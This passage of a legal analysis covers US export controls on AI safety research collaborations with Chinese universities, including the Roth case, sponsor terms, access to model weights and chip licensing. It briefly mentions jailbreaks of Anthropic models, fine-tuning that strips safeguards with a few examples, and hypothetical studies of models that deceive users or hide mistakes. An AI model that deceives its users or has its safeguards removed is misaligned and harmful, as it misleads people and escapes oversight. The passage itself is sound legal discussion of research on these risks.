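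A sponsor usually expects something in return for its money. Suppose Huawei paid for a Berkeley study of why AI models trained to earn a high score learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring, and the researchers were free to publish everything. The researchers could send Huawei a progress report and the unfinished code, and explain their failed experiments on a call, as they could with any other listed partner.

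If Huawei asked for a private version of the code, adapted to its own products, the researchers would not be free to publish that version, and Berkeley would need a license to deliver it. Berkeley would also need a license to deliver a circuit board built during the project.

If a listed sponsor such as Huawei could veto publication, the draft results would be subject to the EAR, and the university would need a license to show them to Huawei. A promise to give Huawei the results 90 days before anyone else could have the same effect, because it would delay publication for commercial advantage rather than to protect a patent. Huawei could receive early copies without a license only if the researchers were free to share the results with everyone else as well.

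The terms matter in the same way when a company contributes access to an AI model instead of money.

### The Optica prize

Researchers can check a contract for such terms only if they know who the sponsor is. In May 2024, Bloomberg News reported that Huawei was the sole funder of a research competition run by the Optica Foundation, the charitable arm of an American scientific society for optics. The competition started in 2022 and offered ten $100,000 prizes a year. Scientists at universities that had banned Huawei's money could enter, and the foundation did not publicly identify the donor.

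Under the agreement, the foundation did not have to name Huawei as the sponsor, and both sides were to keep their relationship confidential. Huawei said it had remained anonymous so the competition would not look like promotion. The foundation's leaders defended anonymous gifts as normal practice, but Optica ended the arrangement after the report.

Keeping a donor secret doesn't void the exclusion. The confidentiality terms covered who paid for the prizes, not what the winners could publish. A winner who was free to publish her results could have shared them with anyone, including Huawei, whether or not she knew who the donor was.

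The secrecy also meant that a professor could unknowingly break her university's ban on Huawei funding or give a federal agency an incomplete account of her support. Nor could she judge who might read what she sent to the foundation. A prize application may describe an invention that the applicant plans to sell, and section 734.8 would not cover that description. If a foundation passed it to a listed donor, the transfer could be an export that required a license, even though the applicant believed she was writing to an American charity.

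A team applying for an AI safety prize can reduce this risk by asking who funds the prize and whether the donor sees applications or progress reports. If the organizers won't answer, the team can include only material that it is free to publish and intends to publish.

### Foreign gifts under scrutiny

Section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires universities to tell the Education Department about foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a calendar year. A single Optica prize was worth less than that. In April 2025, President Trump ordered stricter enforcement of the law. Two days later, the department began investigating Berkeley's reporting of Chinese funding, including money for its joint institute with Tsinghua University in Shenzhen.

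The government has since published more about where the money comes from. *US Universities Got Over $300M From Sanctioned China Entities* (Newsweek, July 2026) described an Education Department spreadsheet of 697 donations totaling $405 million, including $309 million from China. Huawei and Futurewei made 156 of the donations, worth $42 million.

Those totals include money from organizations that are under US restrictions today, even if they weren't when they gave it. Huawei, for example, gave Berkeley $9 million before BIS listed the company. The totals therefore don't measure how much universities accepted from organizations that were already listed.

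Universities still receive such money. They reported $27.6 million from organizations on at least one federal watch list in roughly the second half of 2025, according to *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* (Schecter, Ingram and colleagues, 2026). *US universities took millions from Chinese military-linked entities* (2026) reports that Berkeley was among the recipients. Five departments maintain the ten lists used for this total. Some restrict dealings with an organization, while others only advise caution, so a university may appear in the total without having broken any rule.

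The consequences for a university's federal funding may now be more serious than any export problem with the gift. In July 2026 Sarah Rogers, a State Department official, wrote to the governing boards of major research universities. She said grant-making agencies would check whether universities took money from watch-listed organizations and could withdraw funding from those that did. In August the Pentagon ordered 30 universities, including Harvard, to review their ties to certain institutions in China, Russia and Iran, according to *Pentagon orders security review of 30 universities* (Combs and Ruthven, 2026).

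Reporting a gift does not affect the exclusion. A university can report a Huawei grant on time and still lose the exclusion for the results because the contract lets the company veto publication. If it fails to report the grant, it breaks the law on foreign gifts, but its researchers may still be free to publish all their results and share them with colleagues in Beijing.

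## Government limits on a project: the Roth prosecution

Government agencies also attach conditions to the research they fund, and a researcher who ignores them can go to prison. In 2008 a federal jury in Knoxville convicted J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, of exporting data from an Air Force project on drones. Prosecutors brought the export charges under the Arms Export Control Act and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. Roth was not charged under the EAR, but universities use the case to train their staff on export controls in general, and by 2012 representatives of more than 75 universities had attended government presentations about it.

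### The Air Force contract

Roth studied plasma, the ionized gas found in lightning and fluorescent lamps. He and his former student Daniel Sherman had worked on plasma actuators, electrical devices that steer the air flowing over a wing. The Air Force hoped to use them to control small military drones, and in May 2004 it awarded a design contract to Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company in which Sherman was a principal and Roth a minority owner, according to the Sixth Circuit's decision on Roth's appeal, *United States v. Roth* (2011). A second contract, worth about $750,000, followed in 2005. The company gave Roth and the university a subcontract worth $73,000 a year, according to Golden's *Why the Professor Went to Prison* (2012).

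Roth signed the subcontract in April 2005. It cited a standard Air Force clause on export-controlled data, which GE Aerospace's *Export-Controlled Data Restrictions* (1997) reproduces. Under the clause, the ITAR control all equipment and technical data the contract generates, and no foreign person may have access without an export license and the contracting officer's written approval. Permanent residents are exempt, as under the EAR. The approval requirement also covers representatives of foreign persons, and a US citizen employed by a foreign government or company counts as a "foreign representative".

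Roth assigned two graduate students to the project, an American named Truman Bonds and a Chinese citizen named Xin Dai. Sherman objected to Dai, so they agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without access to it. This separation lasted about two months. By July 2005, Bonds was emailing Dai his weekly reports with Roth's consent, according to Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie's *Government's Trial Brief*. Dai also used the Force Stand, a device built for the project to measure the force an actuator produces, and an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, had access to it. The company had told the Air Force that it did not propose to use any non-US citizens.

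### The warnings and the trip to China

In May 2006 Roth wanted Nourgostar to replace Dai, who was about to graduate. When the company refused, Roth went to Robin Witherspoon, the university's export control officer, and asked the university to seek a license. Witherspoon then learned that Dai had been working on the project for a year without one. Within a week she told Roth by email and telephone that the project was export controlled, and warned him not to take anything from it on his upcoming lecture tour of China. The company's managers gave him a similar warning.

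Roth carried a printed weekly report, a thumb drive with more reports, and a laptop containing a related proposal to DARPA on his trip to China. Taking the electronic files there was an export, even though nobody opened them during the trip. While in China, he also had Dai email him a draft of their joint paper through a Fudan University professor's account. The draft included data and diagrams from the Air Force project. When customs officers searched Roth on his return, they found the printed report and a copy of Witherspoon's email.

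The jury convicted Roth on all 17 counts: one of conspiracy, fifteen of exporting defense articles and services without a license, and one of wire fraud, for depriving the university of his honest services. Some news reports give 18, the total in an indictment that also charged the company, according to the Department of Justice's *University Professor and Tennessee Company Charged with Arms Export Violations* (2008). The judge sentenced Roth to four years in prison and two years of supervised release. Sherman pleaded guilty to conspiracy and served a year, and the company pleaded guilty to ten counts. Prosecutors did not charge the university, which had reported the problem itself, or accuse the two foreign students of wrongdoing.

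### Why his defense failed

Roth told Witherspoon that the project was military but its subject was in the public domain. At trial he testified that he thought the rules "only applied to things that worked", according to Deseret News' *Did man violate secrets law*. He later told Golden that the fundamental research exemption covered his work.

The charges concerned unpublished data from particular tests. Plasma actuators were an open field of research. Researchers in at least half a dozen countries were studying them, and a Russian group had put one on a glider. But other people's publications on a subject do not make an unpublished measurement public.

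The subcontract Roth had signed was a more basic problem for the claim of fundamental research. Under the ITAR, federally funded university research is not fundamental if "specific access and dissemination controls" protect the resulting information, and the subcontract included such controls. Will Mackie, one of Roth's prosecutors, sets out this exception in a set of training slides, *Export Control Laws, Technical Data and Academic Research Projects*. He also labels applied research in the Pentagon's "6.2" budget category, which paid for Roth's project, as subject to export controls. That label is too broad, because the ITAR definition of fundamental research includes applied research. The subcontract's controls better explain why Roth's work did not qualify.

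Writing a paper for publication did not remove those restrictions. In November 2006 the engineering dean told Roth that he had to follow the contract's export controls and needed the university's approval to present Dai's results. Roth never received that approval, but he emailed the draft to Nourgostar in 2007, and the email became part of the case against him.

The Sixth Circuit did not rule on fundamental research. Roth instead argued on appeal that the data were not defense articles, because the next tests would have used a commercially available aircraft. The court rejected this argument because the project's final goal was to put the actuators on military drones, and the ITAR apply to every stage of such work.

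### What prosecutors must prove about knowledge

The Arms Export Control Act makes a violation criminal only if it is willful. Roth argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew the data were on the US Munitions List, which names the items controlled under the ITAR. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, holding that a defendant need only know that the conduct is unlawful. The trial judge had told the jury not to convict Roth if he had merely been careless or made a mistake, or if he had believed in good faith that his conduct was lawful.

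A professor who sincerely misreads an exclusion therefore has a defense, but written warnings make her much harder to believe. In October 2004, months before he signed the subcontract, Roth noted in his own plan that the project was subject to export controls.

Courts have sometimes described the standard differently. The Eighth Circuit once approved a jury instruction that required knowledge of the Munitions List. In 2009 the Seventh Circuit reversed a conviction over a riflescope because the government had not proved the necessary knowledge, according to Crowell & Moring's *DDTC's Failure to Disclose Publicly* (2009). Roth asked the Supreme Court to adopt the stricter standard, but the Court declined to hear his case in 2011.

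Criminal violations of the EAR must also be willful. In their brief, Dedrick and colleagues said the Justice Department considers a general knowledge that the conduct was unlawful enough to show willfulness in all export control cases. The maximum penalty under the EAR is now 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation, according to PolicyRisk (2026). BIS can impose civil penalties without proving willfulness, so a university could be fined for an honest mistake.

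### How the ITAR and EAR exclusions differ

The ITAR treat fundamental research as one form of "public domain" information. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed new definitions of both terms, but the current text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022), keeps the earlier wording on fundamental research. That wording is narrower than section 734.8 in several ways.

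| Question | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the research take place? | At accredited US institutions of higher learning | Anywhere |
| Which research can qualify? | Basic and applied science and engineering | Science, engineering and mathematics |
| Are unpublished results excluded? | Unsettled | Yes, if the researchers intend and are free to publish them |
| What if the researchers accept limits on publication? | The university's research is not fundamental | Restricted results lose the exclusion |
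| What if specific government controls apply? | Federally funded research is not fundamental | Results can qualify once the team has met the controls and is free to publish |

It is unsettled whether unpublished results count as public domain information under the ITAR, which define it as information "which is published" but also allow it to become public through fundamental research. The University of South Florida warns its staff that unpublished results may not qualify unless a federal agency has approved them for public release.

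Most AI safety research on civilian models would fall under the EAR, if either set of rules applied. A project to improve the reliability of software that steers an armed drone could fall under the ITAR, even if the researchers call it safety work and test it first on a commercial drone. The team should determine which rules apply before relying on section 734.8.

The Roth case is little help in deciding when work on a civilian language model counts as fundamental research. The project's military purpose was clear, the contract cited the ITAR, and no appeals court considered how the exclusion applied. Golden also reported in 2012 that Roth was the only university professor or administrator ever prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act, so even for military research the case is a poor guide to where prosecutors would draw the line. The case is more useful for questions that do not depend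 on the technology, such as whether a researcher can ignore a contract's limits on foreign participation because the work is academic.

### Which government conditions count

Note 3 to section 734.8(b) covers government-funded research under "specific national security controls". The Bureau of Industry and Security gives three examples of these controls: a government right to refuse permission to publish, a limit on sharing unpublished information with non-citizens, and a limit on their participation in the research. A general reference to export control law or a general reminder that the government may classify information is not a specific control.

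Whether a contract clause affects the exclusion depends on its wording. Louisiana Tech University notes that one standard Pentagon clause on export-controlled items, 252.225-7048, merely requires the contractor to obey the law. It does not affect the exclusion, whereas the Air Force clause in Roth's subcontract is a specific control. The university also lists a clause, ARL 52.005-4401, that requires researchers to "confer and consult" before releasing information. A duty to consult leaves them free to publish, but the same clause refers to "non-releasable, unclassified information", which suggests that some results may have to stay private. Before signing, a university should ask who decides what is non-releasable.

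Results subject to specific government controls can still qualify for the exclusion if the team has satisfied all the controls and can publish without restriction. If an agency must approve publications, each result qualifies once the agency approves it for unrestricted release. The same applies when a company can veto publication.

A clause that limits only who may take part is harder to interpret. Under paragraph (c), research is not fundamental if the researchers have accepted restrictions for national security reasons, which could disqualify the whole project. But Note 3 lists limits on participation among the controls that a team can satisfy. The better reading is that an all-American team's results qualify for the exclusion if the team follows such a clause and is free to publish. Otherwise the note would have no effect on these projects. Berkeley Lab takes the stricter view that accepting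 citizenship limits forfeits the exclusion, which is safer but goes further than this text.

Before 2016 the EAR dealt with such controls in a separate section, *Government-sponsored research covered by contract controls* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). An export could still use the exclusion, but only if it complied with the agreed controls. So if an agency let a professor send data to one colleague abroad, that transfer could be excluded even though the agency might later block publication. Note 3 now also requires freedom to publish, so permission to share with one person no longer appears to be enough.

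### A Pentagon grant for AI safety

Suppose the Defense Department pays an American university to study whether language models hide their mistakes from the people checking their work. A professor at an unlisted Chinese university, who has her own funding, will be a co-author. Federal grant rules separately determine whether the department may fund work with her university at all.

The agreement includes a clause like the one in Textron Systems' *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement*. The clause bars the university from releasing any unclassified information about the project to outsiders without the agreement officer's written approval, unless the information is already public or the officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research.

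Without such a determination, the Americans are not free to publish, so section 734.8 does not cover their draft or code. Export law would probably still let them send both to the Chinese professor if the material is EAR99, but the contract would prohibit it because she works outside the American university.

The clause restricts release outside the university, so it does not by itself bar a Chinese doctoral student employed in the American laboratory from the project. Showing unapproved EAR99 code to her is a deemed export, but it normally needs no license. If the agreement also contained the Air Force clause from Roth's case, she could not join without a license and written approval.

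If the Americans wait until the officer approves the paper, the Chinese professor can do little more than comment on finished work. Real collaboration requires that the exclusion apply from the start, so the university should ask for a written determination that the project is fundamental research before it accepts the award.

Another solution is to replace the Pentagon's standard release clause, 252.204-7000. Louisiana Tech University says the Pentagon sometimes agrees to use a 1991 version instead, which leaves the contractor free to publish after review. Note 3's examples of specific controls do not include a review in which the agency can only comment, and such a review should leave the results excluded.

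If the Pentagon insists on approving publications, the partners could limit their joint work to a separate project without Pentagon money or restricted data. They would need to plan it so that neither group depends on the other's unpublished results, a separation that Roth's team failed to maintain.

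## Research on a company's unpublished model

A company that pays nothing toward a project can still set conditions on it by lending the researchers a model they could not otherwise study. Much safety research requires more access than a public chatbot provides. Researchers read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, to test whether lies and honest mistakes look different inside it. They need a version without safeguards to find out whether the model could help someone make a poison, because a refusal hides what the model can do. Other experiments require the model's weights.

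Suppose an American university receives all of these from an American company under a contract to study whether a model's activations can be used to detect that it is about to deceive its user. A professor at an unlisted Chinese university helps design the tests and will be a co-author. A Chinese doctoral student works in the American laboratory. The company's material may be subject to the EAR even if the team's results are not, and the contract may limit what the team can publish and who can use the model.

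### What companies offer researchers

Most researchers get less than this. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offered up to $1,000 in API credits through its Researcher Access Program. The API lets a researcher's software send questions to a model on the company's servers. The program was for researchers in countries where OpenAI offers the API, which do not include China. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave similar credits to people working on AI safety through its External Researcher Access Program. These credits let researchers use a model but do not give them a copy of its weights. Under both companies' commercial terms, customers own the model's answers but may not use them to build a competing model.

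Meta went further in February 2023, when it gave the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied. It approved applicants case by case and gave them a nontransferable license for noncommercial research. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online. A university that accepts a company's unpublished weights also has to protect them from leaks.

Anthropic did not allow Claude to be used in China even before it tightened its terms in September 2025. The new terms also barred organizations controlled from China or another unsupported country, wherever they operate, including any more than half owned by companies based there. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such organizations to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve their own models.

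These limits depend on location and ownership rather than citizenship. The doctoral student can use Claude through her American university's account, but the professor in China cannot use it, and neither can an American who works in California for a laboratory with a Chinese parent company. The Americans should not lend the professor their password to get around this.

Companies usually grant deeper access under private contracts, so the most important terms for the deception study would probably be the ones the team negotiates itself.

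### The model as an input

Under the first note to section 734.8(a), using the company's weights in open research does not exempt them from the EAR, so the university has to classify them before sending them anywhere. Since November 2026 the control list has had no entry for model weights as such, and an ordinary language model's weights are probably EAR99. If so, the Americans could normally send them to the unlisted Chinese university under export law, although the contract would surely forbid it. Sending them to a listed university would probably require a license.

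Whether weights are technology or software matters more for inputs than for results, because the deemed export rule covers only technology and source code. If weights are technology, letting a visiting lecturer from a listed university inspect them in the American laboratory may require a license. If they are software, they look more like object code than source code, since people do not write or read them, and the inspection may not be an export. The question is unsettled, so a laboratory with such a visitor should assume that the rule applies.

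Activations can be either inputs to the research or results of it. If the company records them and hands them over in confidence, they are an input. If the team records them in its own experiment, they arise during the research, and the exclusion covers them as long as the team is free to publish them. The company may resist publication, because a large enough collection could help a competitor copy the model.

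Further training creates a similar difficulty. Training the company's model to confess its mistakes, for example, changes the weights only slightly. Publishing the new weights would give away most of what the company supplied, so the team is not free to publish them. Some training methods instead store the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter. The adapter is the team's own result, and the exclusion covers it if the company agrees that the team may publish it.

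| Material in the deception study | Position under the EAR |
|---|---|
| The company's weights and private training notes | Subject to the EAR |
| Activations the company supplied in confidence | Subject to the EAR if they are technology or software |
| Activations the team recorded and may publish | Excluded |
| The company's model after further training | Subject to the EAR unless the team may publish it |
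| An adapter the team may publish | Excluded |
| The team's own code for detecting deception, if it may publish it | Excluded |

A company might also let a university test a model a month before releasing its weights publicly. Section 734.7 might cover the early copy as material given to researchers for eventual publication. But that provision fits a journal article better than a product launch, and a company that can still cancel the release has a weak claim that the model counts as published.

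### Using a model without receiving it

BIS has long held that a person abroad does not receive an export by using a model that stays on the company's own servers. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the agency saw no export when a company let people abroad use software on an American server, provided they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. The November 2026 rule on data centers narrows that position.

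On that basis, the Chinese professor could query the hosted model from her office in Beijing, if the company allowed it, without anyone exporting the model. But the company would be making an export if it gave her the source code of its testing software or explained confidentially how it had trained the model.

BIS's position concerns the use of software and does not clearly settle the status of everything the software produces. A model without safeguards might describe how to grow a controlled pathogen. That description is outside the EAR if it only restates published work, but it may be controlled technology if it adds something useful that nobody has published. A team that would never publish the addition cannot rely on section 734.8. The Americans would be safer running the dangerous prompts themselves and sending their partner only the scores.

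### The control on model weights

For almost two years the EAR had an entry for model weights, 4E091, which the AI Diffusion Rule added. It applied only to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, that were trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model that uses a trillion parameters on every token reaches that total after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Only a handful of companies could afford this, so an academic team would have had such weights only if a company had supplied them.

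The entry left out models whose weights are freely available to the public, as Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes a second exception, for closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if their training exceeded 10^26 operations. A stronger open-weight release by one developer could therefore free some of other developers' closed models from the control.

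Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect. GAO also concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

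The repeal in November 2026 removed 4E091 from the control list, as Morrison Foerster confirms, but a team that sent covered weights to China while the rule was in force may still face some legal risk. Before the repeal, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case and that the EAR separately forbid dealing in unlawfully exported items. It also noted that companies could argue they had relied on the department's announcement. That would be a strong argument, and probably few universities held such weights. A university that did send them to China in 2025 or 2026 should ask a lawyer before sending updates to the same partner.

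### The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it could restrict a model that had no entry on the control list. On June 12 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter covering its Mythos and Fable models. Such a letter tells a particular company that it needs a license for the exports the letter describes. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter to Anthropic followed reports that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use the models to discover and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

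The order applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States" (Anthropic, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

On June 26 a second letter dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations and for the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Every organization without specific approval remained under the controls, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved group as American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump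 administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reproduces his announcement, in which he cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. He did not concede that the department had lacked the power to act.

Lawyers doubted that power for two reasons. Mayer Brown could find no earlier case in which the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled item. By statute, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use something, and the letter did not identify what the Anthropic models were necessary for. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and cannot have referred to modern AI.

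The letter also treated use of a model over the internet as a release. This conflicts with three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that were still on the agency's website. Members of Congress had proposed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes legislates to settle a doubt.

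The department relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a provision of the EAR on military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The EAR provision is an odd basis for an order that also shut out Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

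Section 734.8 would have done little to help the doctoral student resume her work. If using a model counts as a release of technology, a company that opens its model to researchers is releasing an input to their research, and the section's first note leaves such inputs subject to the EAR. Her American colleagues also lost access, so a university group halfway through a study of Fable 5 would have had to stop.

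The team could still have shared what it had already found. The letter restricted two models and did not mention research about them. The EAR provision it cited applies only to items subject to the EAR, and results covered by the fundamental research exclusion are not subject to it. The team could therefore have sent Beijing a graph showing how often Fable 5 deceived its users during those 18 days, if it was free to publish the graph. A transcript containing working attack code would have been much riskier to send.

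It is hard to predict whether the department will do this again. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could next publish a general control, using the temporary category on its control list for newly restricted items. The firm also sets out a narrower view, that the department was concerned only with what these models could do in a cyberattack. A university that depends on a company's most capable model should plan for a sudden loss of access and save any results it may lawfully keep as it goes.

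### Confidentiality and approval terms

Whether the team's results qualify for the exclusion depends on the contract. A promise to keep the company's weights secret does not by itself disqualify the results, since paragraph (b)(2) allows a sponsor to supply proprietary information and check the paper for it.

Paragraph (b)(2) applies to review by "a sponsor of research", a term that section 734.8 does not define. A company that lends a valuable model but pays nothing is probably a sponsor in the ordinary sense, since it contributes something the project needs. The university can remove the doubt with a contract that names the company as a sponsor and lists exactly what it has supplied.

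The list should include the weights, the training notes and any activations the company recorded, but not "all information about the model", because that phrase would cover every result of the deception study.

AI companies may want to review a paper for reasons the regulation does not mention, for example to check whether it would teach readers to defeat their safeguards or embarrass the company. Comments on these points do not affect the exclusion. But a right to refuse consent to publication is a veto like any other sponsor's, and a ban on publishing test scores without permission is a veto over those scores.

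Researchers who get early access to a model must often promise not to disclose their findings until it launches. This promise probably suspends the exclusion, as a promise to wait for a security fix would. The contract should also set a date after which the researchers may publish even if the model hasn't launched, because companies sometimes cancel launches.

The ban on building competing models is less of a problem. It limits what a customer may build with a model's answers, so the team can still publish those answers in a paper. The team should still check before it releases a large set of answers as training data, since the company might object that this helps others build competing models.

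### Excluding Chinese nationals

The company may also insist that no Chinese national use the model. University guidance and the regulation differ on how this condition affects the exclusion.

Florida International University's guidance, *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research*, tells staff that research is fundamental only if they accept no publication or citizenship restriction, "explicitly or unofficially", from any company or government sponsor. A sponsor's right to choose researchers by nationality counts as a restriction even if the sponsor never uses it. Berkeley Lab is equally strict. On this view, one clause about Chinese users would make the whole deception study subject to the EAR, including findings that everyone is free to publish.

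Section 734.8 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations has no explicit rule about limits on participation in research on a private company's model. It mentions such limits only in Note 3 to paragraph (b), which concerns research funded by the US government, and access to a company's model is not government funding.

Paragraph (c) supports the strict view because it requires that the researchers have not accepted "restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons", which covers more than restrictions on publishing. A company that excludes Chinese nationals to protect its methods from Chinese competitors has a proprietary reason, and one that fears military use has a national security reason. Note 3 also supports this view. It treats a limit on participation as a national security control, and results produced under such a control can qualify only if the government paid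 for the research and the team has met the control. Read literally, this excludes privately funded research with such a limit.

However, under paragraph (b), results count as intended for publication if the researchers are free to publish them, so a team that may publish everything passes this test no matter who operated the model. Paragraph (c) starts from research whose results people share broadly, so the restrictions it mentions are most naturally read as restrictions on sharing results. It would also be strange if an all-American team could keep the exclusion when it accepted a limit in a Pentagon contract but lose it when it accepted the same limit from a company.

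I find the second view more persuasive, but the wording of paragraph (c) leaves enough doubt that a team shouldn't rely on that view when a mistake would have serious consequences. If the partner is unlisted and the results are EAR99, a mistake matters little, because the Americans would not have needed a license anyway. If the partner is listed, the team should have the clause removed or get legal advice first. A professor whose university follows the strict view must obey its policy either way.

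The wording of the clause also matters. If Chinese nationals may not operate the model but may see all the results and sign the paper, the company has restricted an input, as it might restrict who enters a server room. A clause that forbids showing unpublished results to Chinese nationals limits sharing of the results themselves. The team is not free to publish while the clause lasts, and its results lose the exclusion on either view.

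Anthropic's 2025 terms probably pass even FIU's test, since they do not select people by nationality. The June 2026 order would not have counted against the research either, because the government imposed it on Anthropic and the researchers had not agreed to any restriction. A university that agrees to exclude a student because of her nationality should also check American anti-discrimination law, which the EAR do not override.

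### The same study on an open-weight model

Most of these questions don't arise if the team studies an open-weight model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) uses the term for models whose trained weights other people can download, run and adapt, unlike models they can reach only through an API. The American and Chinese groups each download the same version. No company reviews the paper or decides who may join, and if the license doesn't restrict redistribution of the weights, section 734.7 excludes them from the EAR.

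The Chinese professor can then record activations herself, repeat an American experiment that looks wrong, and train a modified version of the model and send it back. The Americans can send her their own modified versions as results of fundamental research, provided they are free to publish them. This holds even if her university is on the Entity List, as long as the Americans send only published material and results covered by the fundamental research exclusion.

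The team can also make its own version without safeguards. Gomes cites experiments in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's API to compromise a model's safeguards by training it further on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Their attack also worked on the open-weight model Llama-2. Gomes also cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen examples can remove safeguards within minutes.

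The altered model raises the same problem as the WMDP benchmark. If the team decides that its version without safeguards is too dangerous to release, that version becomes subject to the EAR, even though the original model was a public download. The Americans can avoid exporting the altered version by publishing the method, if that is safe, and letting the Chinese group make its own copy. If the method is also too dangerous to publish, each group should work only with the original model and share scores.

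Federal policy has so far been less strict with open-weight models. 4E091 has an exception for them, and the voluntary framework for reviewing new models that the White House completed in August 2026 apparently leaves them out, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check its exact scope.

The scientific drawback of using an open-weight model is that it may not behave like the closed one the team wanted to study. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and a sign that reveals deception in one model may not reveal it in another that was trained differently. Developers of open-weight models also often keep their training data private, so the team may not be able to tell why a model is deceptive.

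The partners can reduce that problem by dividing the work. They develop the deception test together on an open-weight model and publish the code. The American group then runs the published test on the company's model under a separate contract and sends its Beijing partner only the scores it is free to publish. The Chinese professor never needs access to the company's model. Any restriction the Americans accept to use it applies only to their separate study, as long as the joint paper doesn't depend on the company's confidential material.

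## Advanced chips and remote computing for a joint experiment

Two universities that download the same open-weight model may not have equally good machines to train or run it on. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and added to the restrictions a year later with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Section 734.8 does not cover hardware, so whether an experiment can use these chips depends on where they are and who uses them.

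Suppose an American university and one in Beijing want to find out when, during training, a language model starts to hide its mistakes. They plan to train a seven-billion-parameter model from scratch several times, on a trillion tokens each time, and save copies along the way. Each run takes about 4 × 10^22 operations, or nearly three weeks on 64 of Nvidia's H200 chips working at 40 percent of their top speed. Only the American university has these chips.

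| Arrangement | Unlisted Chinese university | Chinese university whose listing covers everything subject to the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| The Americans send H200 chips | License required, with case-by-case review if the application meets strict conditions | License required, and BIS would probably refuse it |
| The Chinese co-author uses the American cluster remotely | Probably no license for the computing itself | Probably the same, but private software or technical information may need a license |
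| The Americans run the jobs and share results they are free to publish | No license | No license |

### Sending chips to Beijing

An American university needs a license to send an Nvidia H200 chip to any university in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would refuse. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* introduced case-by-case review for chips with a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" (TPP) under 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licenses for faster chips, such as Nvidia's B200.

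The conditions suit a chip manufacturer much better than a university. An applicant must report how many of the chips have gone to American customers and certify that total shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half that number. It must also show that the export won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. A professor with eight spare H200s has no way to get this information. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before they leave the country. The Beijing university would do better to buy from a supplier that can get a license.

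The Chinese university would also need to screen remote users of the chips, and the application must list remote users in China and seven other countries or territories. For a shared campus cluster, that list could include everyone who logs in from a dormitory.

The regulation reserves the presumption of denial for "all other applications", but one sentence in BIS's explanation could be read as keeping it for every buyer headquartered in China. Under that reading, the new policy would apply to very few buyers.

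The new policy covers only exports from the United States. If the American university shipped the same H200s from a campus in Singapore, or handed over a server it already had in Shanghai, it would face the presumption of denial.

The partners also cannot avoid the license requirement by sending the chips to a laboratory that the Beijing university runs abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that exporters need a license for entities headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, wherever those entities are located. The group includes China, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The requirement dates from November 2023. Some exporters had asked whether it still applied after the bureau decided in 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion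 Rule, and the bureau answered that it did.

### Logging in to the American cluster

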